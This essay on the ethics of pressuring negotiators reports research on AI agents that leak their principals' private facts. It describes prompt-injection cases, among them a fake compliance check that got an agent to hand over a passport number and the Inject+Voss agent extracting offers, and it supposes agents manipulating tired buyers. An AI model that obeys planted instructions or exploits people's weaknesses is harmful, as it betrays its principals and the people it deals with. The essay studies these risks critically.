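Suppose Dana lets an AI agent read her calendar and messages and answer the vendor's routine emails. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an agent reveals. They built 10,298 cases. In many of them, an agent has to make progress on a task, such as agreeing a rent, without revealing private facts. A second language model plays the counterparty and tries to reconstruct those facts from the conversation alone, and a third model scores the attempt.

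The leakage score is

L = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where w is the severity of a fact, from 1 to 3, and s is how much of it the counterparty can recover, from 0 to 1. Suppose Dana's agent is protecting her top price (severity 3), her Friday hearing (2) and a holiday booking (1). If its reply reveals the hearing completely and gives a vague hint of the price, with an s of 0.33, the leakage is (0.99 + 2 + 0) / 6, or about 50%.

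The researchers then trained three small models against the counterparty, rewarding them for getting the task done and penalising leakage.

| Model | Leakage | Progress on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, without the training | 11% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, without the training | 19% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | 37% to 6% | 58% to 63% |
| Marin-8B, before and after | 57% to 13% | 51% to 62% |
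| Qwen3-4B, before and after | 58% to 19% | 52% to 60% |

The trained models leaked less and also did better at the task, so they weren't protecting facts by refusing to talk. They didn't start lying instead, since at most 3.1% of the 500 replies checked from each model contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. Prompting a model to be loyal was less reliable than training. It nearly halved Llama's leakage but barely changed Marin's. AI judges produced these scores, although human raters agreed with them fairly well on a small sample.

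When the trained models leaked information, they typically made a legitimate request and added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. For example, Dana's agent might ask to sign by Thursday and explain that Dana is in court on Friday. The counterparty also learned more by reading the same replies repeatedly. In one analysis, four attempts together recovered 26% to 39% more facts than any single attempt.

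### Tricking the other side's agent

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, compared the tactics a counterparty might use. The test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, puts the agent in 252 situations, including refunds, hospital bills and second-hand sales, and repeats each one with seven versions of the counterparty. The counterparty follows a script, so differences in the results come from the agent and the tactic. Four of the versions make the same concessions as a cooperative counterparty and differ only in what they say.

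Liu ran 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A breach meant that an agent accepted terms worse than its principal's limit, acted without a required approval, or disclosed protected information. Compared with the cooperative version, the share of negotiations with a breach changed as follows:

| What the counterparty adds | Change in breaches |
|---|---|
| An instruction planted in its message | +16 points |
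| A pretext for a private fact, or a probe of the principal's limit | +4 points |
| A false deadline | +1 point, which could be chance |
| An invented legal or policy cap | No change |

Prompt injection is planting an instruction in text that an AI system will read, in the hope that the system obeys it. In one negotiation, the counterparty used a fake compliance check in a message to demand the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. Depending on the model, agents obeyed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. For nine of the 17 models, some other pressure worked better than prompt injection.

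Many agents disclosed information without being tricked. Depending on the model, they disclosed sensitive personal facts in 3% to 33% of all negotiations and their principal's limit in 2% to 80%. A simple rule-following agent that normally captured 70% of the available gain got nothing once it added a sentence revealing its limit. That loss is close to a worst case, because Liu's script exploits such a disclosure more fully than today's language models tend to. The test also left out the leading commercial models and ran the others with little or no step-by-step reasoning. It supports the ranking of tactics better than any estimate of how often a current commercial agent would reveal Dana's information.

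A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed what a persuader can gain. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Inject+Voss, one of the agents that claimed the most value, used prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal what they might offer. If a counterpart then proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that.

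Inject+Voss obtained bargaining positions and no facts about anyone's family, though an agent that can see Dana's calendar might well reveal those too. It also ranked near the bottom for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall result. Walsh notes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a human would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate. The organisers didn't test injection systematically, so this one success is weak evidence of how often the tactic works.

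Under contextual integrity, injection is clearly wrong, because Dana let her agent see the calendar so that it could work for her, and the vendor deliberately broke those terms. If her agent mentions the hearing unprompted, the information has still gone where she didn't want it to go, but the vendor did nothing to cause that. The vendor must then decide what to do with the information, like someone who has opened a letter meant for another person.

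### What data protection law adds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses part of this problem through its principle of purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not then process it in ways incompatible with them. If Dana emails the vendor's office about her hearing so that they can find another day, the office has collected the date for scheduling, and forwarding it to the people who set the price would be hard to defend. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the organisation must consider, among other things, the context in which it collected the data and the possible consequences for the person, which is close to what Nissenbaum asks.

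The GDPR is stricter about criminal records. Article 10 lets an organisation process data about convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. It has no general exception for convictions that are public, so a vendor that filed an old newspaper report about Dana would need a specific legal basis, even if it never planned to threaten her. Health data also has special protection, with an exception for facts that the person they concern has manifestly made public. That exception may not cover Dana's post about her son's illness, because the data is about him and he didn't post it.

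The law is more permissive about a fact that the vendor holds lawfully. If the vendor reads the docket to prepare for the negotiation, it is using the data for its original purpose. It would probably claim a "legitimate interest", which means weighing its own interests against Dana's, and the regulation doesn't specify the result when the interest is a better price. The vendor would normally have to tell her within a month that it held the data. If it did so before the deal closed, she would at least know why it was holding out.

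The GDPR also covers only data that an organisation processes by computer or keeps in a filing system, so it does not cover a representative who overhears something about the hearing in a corridor and only remembers it. Dana can demand to see her data, object to its use or claim compensation, but doing so does not automatically reopen the contract. In the United States, according to Diamantis, privacy laws are mostly state laws and still rely largely on giving people notice and a choice.

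### The same fact, used kindly

Purpose limitation is a rule about use, and none of Nissenbaum's five questions is about use. This causes a problem when the vendor finds the hearing on the docket and moves Friday's meeting to help Dana. The sender, recipient, subject, type and terms are the same as when it used the hearing to hold out for more money. If the vendor wronged her by taking the information out of its setting when it held out for more money, it seems to have wronged her in the same way when it moved the meeting.

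A defender could accept that conclusion. Dana might be uneasy if the vendor told her it had moved the meeting because of her custody case, which she had never mentioned to anyone there. She might have preferred to ask for another day herself without giving a reason. A tactful vendor could offer several dates without explaining why, although it would then be hiding what it knew. But even if the kindness is somewhat intrusive, few people would think it as bad as the higher price.

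The defender could instead appeal to the purposes of the setting. Parents need to attend custody hearings, so a supplier that reads the docket and schedules around a hearing helps the court do its work, while one that charges more because of the hearing does not. This gives the answer most people would expect, but only by defining each flow of information by what the supplier meant to do with it.

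Nissenbaum reports that Anupam Datta, who helped to formalise the theory, has urged her to add a sixth question, about how the information is used, and that she is increasingly persuaded. American privacy rules for health and finance already refer often to use. With that question added, the new date can be acceptable under the theory and the higher price wrong.

The addition has a drawback, however. Diamantis quotes Lisa Austin's warning that we can often describe the misuse of information more precisely as something else, such as harassment or defamation. If holding out is wrong because the vendor takes advantage of Dana's difficulty, a critic could make that objection without mentioning privacy. The theory contributes more when the complaint is about how the vendor got the fact, as with the sealed record or the tricked AI agent.

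The view also helps explain what is wrong when Dana mentions the hearing herself. She tells the vendor about Friday so that they can choose another day. If the vendor holds out for $885,700 instead of moving the meeting, it breaks the terms on which she told it, even though it hasn't searched for anything, lied or made a threat. A vendor that found the hearing on the docket had no such understanding with her, so a critic of its higher price needs a different argument.

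## The view that the wrong lies in turning a representative against those she represents

A vendor that holds out for $885,700 because of Dana's custody hearing is charging the hospital group for a problem that only Dana has. Most negotiators act for someone else, as lawyers, diplomats and purchasing managers do, and their principals don't share their private worries. A critic can therefore object on the group's behalf that it sent Dana to look after its money, and the vendor is using her private life to give her a reason to look after herself instead.

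### Why a small stake magnifies a threat

Suppose the hospital group ties Dana's bonus to the price. She gets 5% of whatever she saves below the group's $1,000,000 limit, and she loses 5% of anything she spends above it. The vendor threatens to reveal her conviction unless she signs, and exposure would cost her $10,000. If she signs at a price p, she gets 0.05 × (1,000,000 − p). If she refuses, she gets no bonus and loses the $10,000. Signing is better for her as long as

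0.05 × (1,000,000 − p) > −10,000

which is true at any price below $1,200,000. At that price she would lose $10,000 through the bonus scheme, the same as exposure would cost her, and the group would be paying $200,000 more than its limit.

If s is her share of the price and E is what exposure would cost her in dollars, the highest price she would accept is 1,000,000 + E/s. The smaller her share, the more the threat can raise the price. With a share of five percent, she loses only $1 of her own money for every extra $20 the vendor takes from the group.

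| Dana's share of the savings | Highest price she would accept to avoid a $10,000 loss |
|---|---|
| 100% (buying for herself) | $1,010,000 |
| 20% | $1,050,000 |
| 5% | $1,200,000 |
| 1% | $2,000,000 |

If she earns a fixed salary, s is zero and the formula sets no limit. In practice, she would be limited by her conscience and by the fear of being asked why she paid so much. A price of $1,200,000 against a limit of $1,000,000 would surely attract attention.

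The vendor is safer asking for a price that looks normal. In Nash's model, if any refusal might lead to disclosure, as assumed earlier, the threat raises the price by half of E/s, from $800,000 to $900,000. That is still within the group's limit, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. Dana's bonus falls from $10,000 to $5,000, and after that saving the group is $95,000 worse off. The vendor gains $100,000 by threatening $10,000 of damage, whereas the same threat would have gained it $5,000 if Dana had been buying for herself.

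### Private favours

The vendor can use the same gap between Dana's interests and the group's without threatening her. To get her to accept $900,000 instead of $800,000, it only has to make up the $5,000 she would lose from her bonus. If it pays $10,000 towards her custody lawyer, she is $5,000 better off and the vendor is $90,000 better off. The group loses the $95,000 that the other two gain.

The objection to the vendor's offer has to come from the hospital group, which is paying Dana to bargain hard while the vendor offers her money not to. Critics who look for a threat or clouded judgement find little to object to, because Dana can turn the money down and be no worse off, and she may have thought the offer over calmly.

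Commercial bribery law follows similar reasoning. Broadly, commercial bribery means giving an employee or agent a private benefit, without the employer's consent, to influence how she handles the employer's business. Consent matters because an employer that knows about a benefit can guard against its influence by checking the price or sending someone else.

This reasoning also casts doubt on the open offer of an early closing, which is mostly acceptable on the other views. When Dana was buying for herself, she paid $12,500 more for something worth $20,000 to her, but when she is buying for the hospital group, the group pays the extra $12,500 and she gets the free Friday. The vendor may mean well and has hidden nothing from her, but it is offering her a private benefit at her employer's expense. Telling the group would solve the problem, because the group could then choose whether to pay more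 to keep its negotiator or send a colleague instead. The vendor could also close early without raising the price.

### Corrupting or coercing an envoy

The clearest legal statement of this view is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Under Article 50, as reprinted by the legal organisation AALCO, a state may treat its consent to a treaty as invalid if another negotiating state obtained it by corrupting its representative, directly or indirectly. Under Article 51, consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the representative through acts or threats directed against him.

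In *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the International Law Commission (1966) explained that by coercion it meant any threat that affects the representative as an individual and not as an organ of the state. Its examples include a threat to injure a member of his family and a threat to "ruin his career by exposing a private indiscretion", which is almost exactly what the vendor threatens to do to Dana. The draft referred to threats against the representative "personally", but the conference that adopted the convention dropped the word after Austria pointed out that someone might threaten his family instead.

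*Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a scholarly commentary on Article 51, traces the rule to a theory of representation. On this theory, a state can consent only through people, so if its envoy signs out of private fear, the state only appears to consent. The commentary quotes the jurist Paul Reuter, who wrote that coercion and corruption both tend to put a private person in the place of an organ of the state.

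The theory helps explain why, until the end of the Second World War, most writers thought that a treaty was void if someone had threatened the envoy but valid if someone had threatened his country with war. This distinction is easier to understand if the concern is whether the envoy was speaking for his country than if the concern is harm, since a war harms far more people. Some jurists rejected the distinction even then. F. De Visscher argued in 1931 that a state and its organs have a single will, so coercing the state should also invalidate a treaty. The Vienna Convention now covers threats of force against the state in a separate article.

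Some members of the Commission thought that corruption was a kind of fraud and didn't need its own article. The majority replied that it undermines the representative's consent in a special way, and that attempts to corrupt envoys are more likely than attempts to coerce them. They chose the strong word "corruption" so that a state could not escape a treaty because of "a small courtesy or favour". By that standard the vendor could safely move Friday's meeting, but paying Dana's lawyer would be much riskier.

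Under the article on corruption, a state whose envoy took a bribe may decide to keep the treaty. Under the article on coercion, a state's consent is void automatically if its envoy was coerced. Corruption must be attributable to another negotiating state, but coercion counts whoever is responsible for it. When a treaty is invalid, the parties can normally ask each other to restore the earlier position as far as possible, but the International Law Commission's (1966) draft did not let a state responsible for the corruption or coercion ask for this.

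Article 51 has limits that would matter in a case like Dana's. According to *Coercion of a Representative of a State*, the state claiming coercion has to prove it and show that fear contributed to the signature, though fear need not have been the only motive. Pressure that involves no fear doesn't count, so an exhausting late session would not be enough. The article also doesn't apply if the treaty needs ratification and nobody has threatened the people who ratify it, though at least one Commission member disagreed.

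The equivalent for Dana would be a contract that her board has to approve. The board's approval is a safeguard if its members know what the goods should cost, but if they see only a price of $900,000 and a limit of $1,000,000, they may approve the contract without suspecting anything. Some jurists would treat a state's ratification under such a false impression as a case of fraud.

### Hácha in Berlin

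The Commission's main example of coercion was Germany's treatment of Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia. He and his foreign minister went to Berlin on 14 March 1939 at Hitler's suggestion. According to the Nuremberg record on the history site PHDN, the Germans told him that their troops already had orders to march, and that Bohemia and Moravia would escape destruction only if he agreed to their incorporation into the Reich. Hácha signed the agreement after Hermann Göring added that he would destroy Prague from the air.

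Göring seems to have made little effort to hide the threat. Nevile Henderson, then the British ambassador in Berlin, reported confronting him about it in May and wrote that Göring did not deny it (*Extract from letter from Sir Nevile Henderson to Lord Halifax*, 1939). Prague Castle's *Emil Hacha* includes Hácha's account from April, in which Göring warned that the castle and the cathedral would be blown up within hours. Yet the declaration Hácha signed makes his agreement look voluntary, stating that he "confidently placed the fate of the Czech people" in Hitler's hands (Nuremberg Trials Project, 1939).

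The International Law Commission compared the Germans' methods to the "third degree", meaning brutal interrogation. One member, Roberto Ago, thought the comparison too strong. In the *Summary record of the 890th meeting* (1966), Humphrey Waldock, who was in charge of the draft, answered that the Germans had locked up the Czechoslovak signatories without food and threatened them constantly until they signed. Ago withdrew his objection.

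Hácha's case only partly fits this view. Hunger and confinement put pressure on him personally and might have made him sign to save himself. The threat to bomb Prague depended on his loyalty, because a president who didn't care about the city could have ignored it. The Commission put threats against a state in a different article, and one of its members, Milan Bartoš, said that threatening to expose an envoy's private life and threatening to bomb his country's cities were completely different things. The vendor is counting on Dana to put herself before the hospital group, whereas Göring's threat could work on a president who put his people first.

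### Surveillance at the United Nations

In early 2003, the United States wanted the UN Security Council's support for a war against Iraq. The *Observer*, a British newspaper, published what it said was a memo from America's National Security Agency announcing a "surge" in surveillance of other members' delegations. According to Dawn's *Secret US campaign to win UN votes*, the agency wanted to know how delegations would vote and what their policies, negotiating positions, alliances and "dependencies" were. In the memo, it also requested anything that could give American policymakers "an edge".

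CBS News' *U.S. Snooped On U.N. Members* dates the memo to 31 January, but the Los Angeles Times (2003) gives 21 January. The *Observer* said it had verified the memo, while American officials refused to confirm or deny the surveillance.

Most of what the memo lists concerns governments. An American diplomat who knew how another country planned to vote could bargain better with its envoy, but the envoy would still be acting for his own country. According to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Is Tapping the Phones of U.N. Security Council Members*, the *Observer* also reported that the operation covered delegates' home telephones. A call from home is more likely to reveal a debt or an affair, and the memo's wording is broad enough to include such things. But the memo does not mention pressuring individual delegates, and the press reports do not describe anyone doing so. The memo is much stronger evidence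 that the American government wanted information about the delegates than that it meant to turn them against their own countries.

The delegates took the news calmly. CBS News reported that the Russian ambassador considered the spying part of the game and that Bulgaria's envoy called it a badge of honour. Their attitude resembles Carr's. They might have reacted differently if an American diplomat had brought up a child's illness the day before the vote.

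### Investigating an opponent and his lawyer

In December 2015, Spencer Meyer brought an antitrust case against Travis Kalanick, the head of the ride-hailing company Uber. Meyer sued on behalf of himself and others in the same position, so he and his lawyer, Andrew Schmidt, were both representatives. Uber hired a firm called Ergo to investigate Meyer. According to the judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order* (Rakoff, 2016), Ergo promised a report that would highlight "all derogatories", meaning anything discreditable.

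Ergo's investigator had no licence for such work in New York. He approached 28 acquaintances and colleagues of Meyer and Schmidt under false pretences, such as claiming to be profiling rising figures in conservation. He secretly recorded calls with eight people and asked one of them about personal issues that might affect Meyer's professional reputation. The finished report contained almost nothing negative about Meyer, but it noted that he might be particularly sensitive to publicity that damaged his reputation.

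Uber said it had wanted to find out whether Meyer was a danger to its staff. The judge was "profoundly skeptical" and thought it more likely that the company wanted derogatory personal information it could use to intimidate Meyer and his lawyer, or to prejudice the court against them. He was inferring the company's purpose, and the ruling doesn't describe anyone threatening either man.

The judge barred Uber and Kalanick from using the findings in the case, and barred them and Ergo from further background investigations by unlawful, fraudulent or unethical means. He still allowed inquiries relevant to the case, including whether Meyer was suitable to represent the others. This exception fits the view, because the people Meyer represented had an interest in knowing whether he would serve them faithfully, but none in Uber finding a way to frighten him into settling cheaply. The named plaintiff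 in such a case often has only a small share of the total at stake, much like Dana with her 5%.

However, the judge did not rely on this argument. He objected to the lies told to third parties and the danger to the court's search for the truth, and said people need to be able to sue a company without its investigators deceiving their friends. He would presumably have objected just as strongly if Meyer had sued only for himself.

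Lawyers also have a professional duty to people who are not their clients. The American Bar Association's *Rule 4.4*, a model for state rules, forbids tactics whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden another person. It also forbids gathering evidence in ways that violate that person's legal rights, which would rule out unlawfully obtaining Dana's sealed record.

The ban on embarrassment is harder to apply to the threat, because a lawyer could say he made it to get a better price. According to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others*, the rule covers only conduct with no substantial *legitimate* purpose, and still permits aggressive but lawful advocacy. The lawyer would therefore have to defend exposing an irrelevant conviction as a legitimate way to bargain. The North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons* (2006) gives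 a comparable example of misconduct, in which a lawyer tries to degrade someone by bringing up matters he doesn't reasonably believe are relevant. The legal commentary *Saber-rattling* argues that the model rule clearly applies to lawyers' threats.

Texas's *Rule 4.04 Respect for Rights of Third Persons* forbids a lawyer to threaten criminal or disciplinary charges solely to gain an advantage in a civil matter. All these rules protect the person under pressure, whether or not she represents anyone.

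### When there is nobody to betray

A tenant who negotiates her own rent represents only herself. If her landlord gets her to pay more by threatening to tell the neighbours about an old conviction, she pays the extra rent herself, and the landlord hasn't turned her against anyone. This seems just as bad as what the vendor did, but this view gives no reason to object to it.

It also gives an incomplete account of what happens to Dana. If an insurer reimbursed the hospital group's $95,000, the group would have little left to complain about, but Dana would still have gone through a custody case while a stranger threatened to expose her. And loyalty is not always worth protecting. Few people would blame the police for offering a kidnapper's go-between a private reward to reveal where the hostage is.

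A defender of the view can accept all this and still say that the vendor also wrongs the hospital group. It is less clear how far that wrong extends. A threat or a bribe gives Dana a new reason to neglect the group's interests. But she already wanted to finish by Thursday, and the vendor that holds out for $885,700 merely profits from that wish. The articles on treaties cover only corruption and coercion, and a broader rule would be hard to follow, since nearly every negotiator sometimes wants to finish more than she wants to keep bargaining for her employer.

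### What it costs to tell

Dana may be able to defeat the threat by telling the hospital group about the conviction herself, because the vendor would then have nothing to reveal to it. But if the $10,000 loss would come from the group's reaction, she would lose the same amount by telling it. That loss would cancel the $10,000 bonus she would earn by agreeing a price of $800,000, whereas she would keep a $5,000 bonus if she gave in at $900,000. Telling the group would therefore save it $95,000, after accounting for her larger bonus, but leave her $5,000 worse off than giving in.

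The group could change this cheaply by promising in advance to be lenient with employees who report such threats. If telling the group cost Dana only $2,000, she would end up with $8,000, and even a purely selfish negotiator would do better to report the vendor. The promise must be believable and come before the threat, because Dana would raise suspicion by asking how the group would treat someone with a conviction.

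She could instead hand the negotiation to a colleague, who has no reason to fear the vendor. She would lose her $10,000 bonus and have to explain why she was stepping aside. She could cite Friday's hearing, but only if she was willing to tell her employer about the custody case. The vendor might still reveal the conviction, to show future buyers that it carries out its threats.

Neither step helps much if the vendor threatens to tell the family court instead, or to harm her son. Legal action would also require disclosure, because to get out of the contract on the basis of the threat, the group would have to prove what the vendor threatened to reveal. A state relying on Article 51 may likewise have to expose its envoy's secret. The court sealed Dana's record so that she would not have to explain it to people like her employer. If she tells the group, the vendor has forced her to give up that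 protection, even if the group treats her kindly.

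## Whether an AI persuader should meet a stricter standard

Suppose the vendor replaces its representative with an AI agent that searches records, sets prices and writes to Dana with little supervision. One view is that the same standard should apply, because a threat is the same act whoever sends it. Another is that the agent should meet a stricter standard than the representative did. A third compares the agent to a lawyer, who owes the client every lawful effort.

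### The same act, the same wrong

If Dana reads an email hinting that her conviction will come out unless she signs, she faces the same choice whether a person or a program wrote it. Earlier critics held that such pressure is wrong because of what it does to her judgement, options, privacy or loyalty to the hospital group, and a program can affect all of these.

A separate standard would also be easy to avoid. If the representative may send a late-night offer but the agent may not, the vendor can have the agent write the offer and choose the hour, and have the representative send it, which would leave Dana no better off.

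The argument supports the claim that the acts are equally wrong better than it supports applying the same rules to both. On many roads, Britain sets a lower speed limit for heavy lorries than for cars because lorries can do more damage, though it is no more wrong to run someone over in a lorry than in a car. Similarly, one can think that a human and an AI agent would wrong Dana equally and still want stricter rules for the agent because of what it can do to everyone else.

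### Reasons to ask more of an AI

The cost of investigating people used to protect most of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee's search costs $100, that one negotiator in 20 has something in the records worth using, and that using it moves the price by 5%. An average search then earns 0.25% of the contract's value, so it is profitable only on contracts above $40,000. If an AI agent can search for $1, the threshold falls to $400. Dana's contract was always large enough to justify an employee's search. The people newly exposed would be those in smaller deals, such as tenants, patients and people selling used cars.

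An agent that handles thousands of negotiations can compare appeals and keep those that work. Each message might look harmless, and a pattern such as worried parents paying more would be visible only in the vendor's combined results. Researchers dispute how much personal data adds to an AI's persuasiveness, but at this scale even a small effect would be worth a lot to the vendor.

In *Game Over*, the law professor Eidenmüller (2024) predicts that software will profile negotiators and make their reservation prices much harder to hide. If both sides could estimate each other's reservation price equally well, they might quickly agree on the midpoint, which is $800,000 in Dana's case. But he expects large businesses to have better data and tools, and to offer the other side barely more than it could get elsewhere. The hospital group's price would then approach $1,000,000.

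Eidenmüller's main example is milder than his prediction. In 2022, Walmart began using a chatbot from the company Pactum to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts. It reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers that took part and saved an average of 1.5%. The chatbot offered suppliers a menu of terms, and Eidenmüller doesn't describe it using information about anyone's private life. He also stresses Walmart's market power, which predates the chatbot. His essay gives a reason to worry about unequal bargaining power, but he proposes no legal rule, and we can learn little from the example about the use of personal facts.

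Another difference is that the agent has no sick child or old conviction for Dana to find, so she can't pressure it in the same way. This seems the weakest reason for a stricter standard, since some human representatives have nothing to hide either and nobody holds them to a stricter standard. Dana could also still threaten the reputations of the vendor's managers.

Automation could also make a threat more believable. If an agent would automatically disclose Dana's conviction once talks failed, and nobody could stop it, the vendor would have the kind of conditional commitment that Nash's theory of threats requires. A rule that no agent may disclose a personal fact without a human decision would remove this advantage.

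Finally, it may be hard to find anyone to blame. The vendor's manager never read the messages, the developer had never heard of Dana, and nobody can usefully punish a model. Under English law, whether a threat counts as blackmail depends partly on what the person making the demand believed about it. If the agent composed the threat unprompted and no employee saw it, there may be no person whose beliefs a court could consider.

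Those who favour a single standard can reply that the vendor should be liable for its agent, as employers are for much of what their staff do. Dana could then sue the vendor. But liability wouldn't help the many people who never learn that an agent used a personal fact against them. For them, the rules on what the agent may do matter more.

### The zeal owed to a user

American lawyers traditionally speak of representing a client zealously within the bounds of the law, and an AI agent's user might expect the same. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have only an agent to help her against a landlord with several lawyers. If the agent is more scrupulous than those lawyers, she is at a disadvantage. She might also ask why a software company should decide which lawful tactics she may use in a dispute about her own home.

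The comparison with lawyers is a good argument against an agent that volunteers its user's limit or softens her demands out of concern for the landlord. It is a weaker defense of using his family troubles, because the model rule on respect for third persons also restricts what lawyers may do with those. Anyone who wants agents to be as zealous as lawyers should accept the same restrictions for agents.

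A human representative may also refuse to mention a child's illness to get a better price, whatever their manager wants, and the manager might be ashamed to ask. An AI agent that follows any lawful instruction removes this informal check, because it won't refuse and the manager doesn't have to ask another person.

### Letting an agent deceive for you

In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) tested whether people are more willing to deceive through an agent. They gave Americans recruited online a list of 17 tactics, adapted from the SINS questionnaire, and asked how readily they would authorise each, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). Some imagined negotiating for themselves over something important, such as a house, and others imagined programming an agent to do it.

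In the first study, with 741 people, the average score for accepting deceptive tactics was 4.17 among those programming an agent and 3.86 among those negotiating directly, a small gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. A second study, with 173 people, found a similar gap (4.00 against 3.74), but it could have been chance. In the first study, experienced negotiators accepted more deception than novices when they imagined bargaining in person, but novices accepted nearly as much as they did when using an agent.

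In the third study, 190 people instructed an agent, spent ten minutes bargaining with what they thought was another participant's agent, and could then change their instructions. Average willingness to deceive fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among those who had faced a fair opponent. It rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among those who had faced a tough one, though that rise alone could be chance. The opponent's rudeness made no reliable difference. The tough agents made greedy opening demands but never lied, so people seem to set their standards partly by how hard their last opponent pushed.

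These results conflict with a 2018 finding by de Melo and colleagues that people treated others more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they dealt with them in person. Mell and colleagues also defined deception broadly. Their score includes hiding one's real limit, which most negotiators consider fair. In the first study, people accepted withholding information (5.09) far more readily than misrepresentation (3.69).

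None of the 17 tactics involves a private fact. The closest are in a group about positive emotion, which includes expressing sympathy with the opponent's plight and giving the impression that the agent cares about the opponent's welfare. This group averaged 4.87, and the researchers classed it as building rapport, not as deception. But an agent that gives Dana the impression that it cares about her son may well be misleading her, even if everything it says about him is true.

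### Manipulation without a manipulator

Suppose the vendor trains a model by rewarding it only for the closing price. After many negotiations, the model tends to send anxious buyers its final offer late at night. Nobody programmed it to do this, and nobody can find anything in the model that represents tiredness or a custody hearing. It is hard to say whether this model manipulates Dana.

Many philosophers think that a manipulator must have a certain aim. Noggle argued in 1996 that the manipulator aims to move the other person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideal settings. Marcia Baron says the manipulator must intend to get the other person to do something, and must care too little about her as someone who makes her own decisions. Fleur Jongepier and Klenk cite Baron's example of an odd apology, in which someone apologises for manipulating you but says they never realised they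 were doing it. They point out that if technology can't have intentions, then on this view it can only be a tool, and the manipulator must be a human being who uses it.

In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jessica Pepp and three co-authors consider dropping the requirement of intent. Barnhill and Allen Wood both define manipulation mainly by the kind of influence involved, and Wood thinks that advertising and the free market can manipulate people without any individual manipulator. If so, the deal-closing model could manipulate Dana without intending anything.

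The difficulty is that other things could also cause false beliefs, needless fears and pointless desires. In the chapter's example, Jane, who has a superstitious fear of stepping on cracks, mistakes a streak of mud for one. She becomes afraid and wants to walk round it for no good reason, but it seems absurd to say that the mud manipulated her.

The model differs from the mud in a way that doesn't depend on either having a mind. The model sends late offers because earlier buyers paid more when it did, whereas the mud isn't there because it frightens Jane. On Klenk's account, a manipulator uses what works without caring whether it reveals reasons. That seems to fit a system rewarded only for the price it gets. But carelessness is usually a fault in someone who could have taken care, and calling the model careless may be no more accurate than calling a thermostat inattentive.

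Pepp and her co-authors suggest two ways around the problem. We could talk as if machines manipulate, just as we say that a crime scene suggests a burglary without thinking the scene has opinions. Or we could ask what we need the concept of manipulation for. If we need it to identify and reduce certain troubling kinds of influence, a definition that includes machines may be more useful, even if the ordinary one leaves them out.

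How we define manipulation affects research and policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common definition: influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. A system could meet this definition without having intentions in the ordinary sense. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), Klenk argues that good research depends heavily on how we conceive of manipulation. People who test models also draw on this philosophical work. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites Barnhill, Cohen and Klenk.

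In most commercial cases, it may be enough to look at the people involved. The manager who chose price as the model's only reward could have taken care and didn't. If he later sees from the records that the model sends anxious buyers their offers at eleven at night, and he leaves it running, he is knowingly profiting from their anxiety. This doesn't cover the first few buyers, who paid too much before anyone could have noticed the pattern.

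An agent built on a language model may also write out its plans. If the agent writes that Dana will be too tired to argue on Thursday and then schedules its offer for that night, the requirement of an aim is easier to meet, although philosophers could still dispute whether the text expresses an intention.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes Claude's principals, on whose behalf it acts, from other people in a conversation. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Claude may not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant.

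These rules clearly forbid the Thursday-night offer if the agent relies on Dana's exhaustion. They are less clear about whether the agent may infer her deadline and hold out for $885,700. The agent would not be lying, and it has no duty to get her a good price, but many people wouldn't call this tactic considerate.

Dana's standing also depends on how the vendor sets up the conversation. Anthropic treats both the operator (usually the business that builds a service on Claude) and the user (who talks to that service) as principals. If Dana types into a chat window on the vendor's website, she is a user, and users have some protections that operators can't remove. If she exchanges emails with an agent that works for the vendor, she is more likely to be a non-principal. Her interests are the same in both cases, so it would be odd if the vendor could weaken her position by switching to email.

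A vendor could also keep the reason for its tactics from the agent. Anthropic wants Claude to follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business might plausibly have a reason for it, but to give less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do. An instruction to hold the price until Thursday night sounds ordinary. If another program reads the court docket and passes only that instruction to Claude, Claude cannot know that it is exploiting a custody case.

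OpenAI revised its rules on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company organised them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, respect for people's agency, and care. Under a new section, the model should use context, memory and personalisation proportionately, with respect for privacy and the user's control. This helps a user whose assistant remembers too much about her, but it is less clear how it helps Dana when the vendor is the user.

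Other parts of the spec may protect Dana better. The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a red line against using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the red lines are unchanged. An offer timed for Dana's worst evening is targeted. But the red line also mentions people's participation in civic life, so OpenAI may have been thinking of larger campaigns, not a supplier's sales tactics. thezvi adds that the highest-level rules, which users can't override, now put more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of the law. The threat to reveal Dana's conviction involves both.

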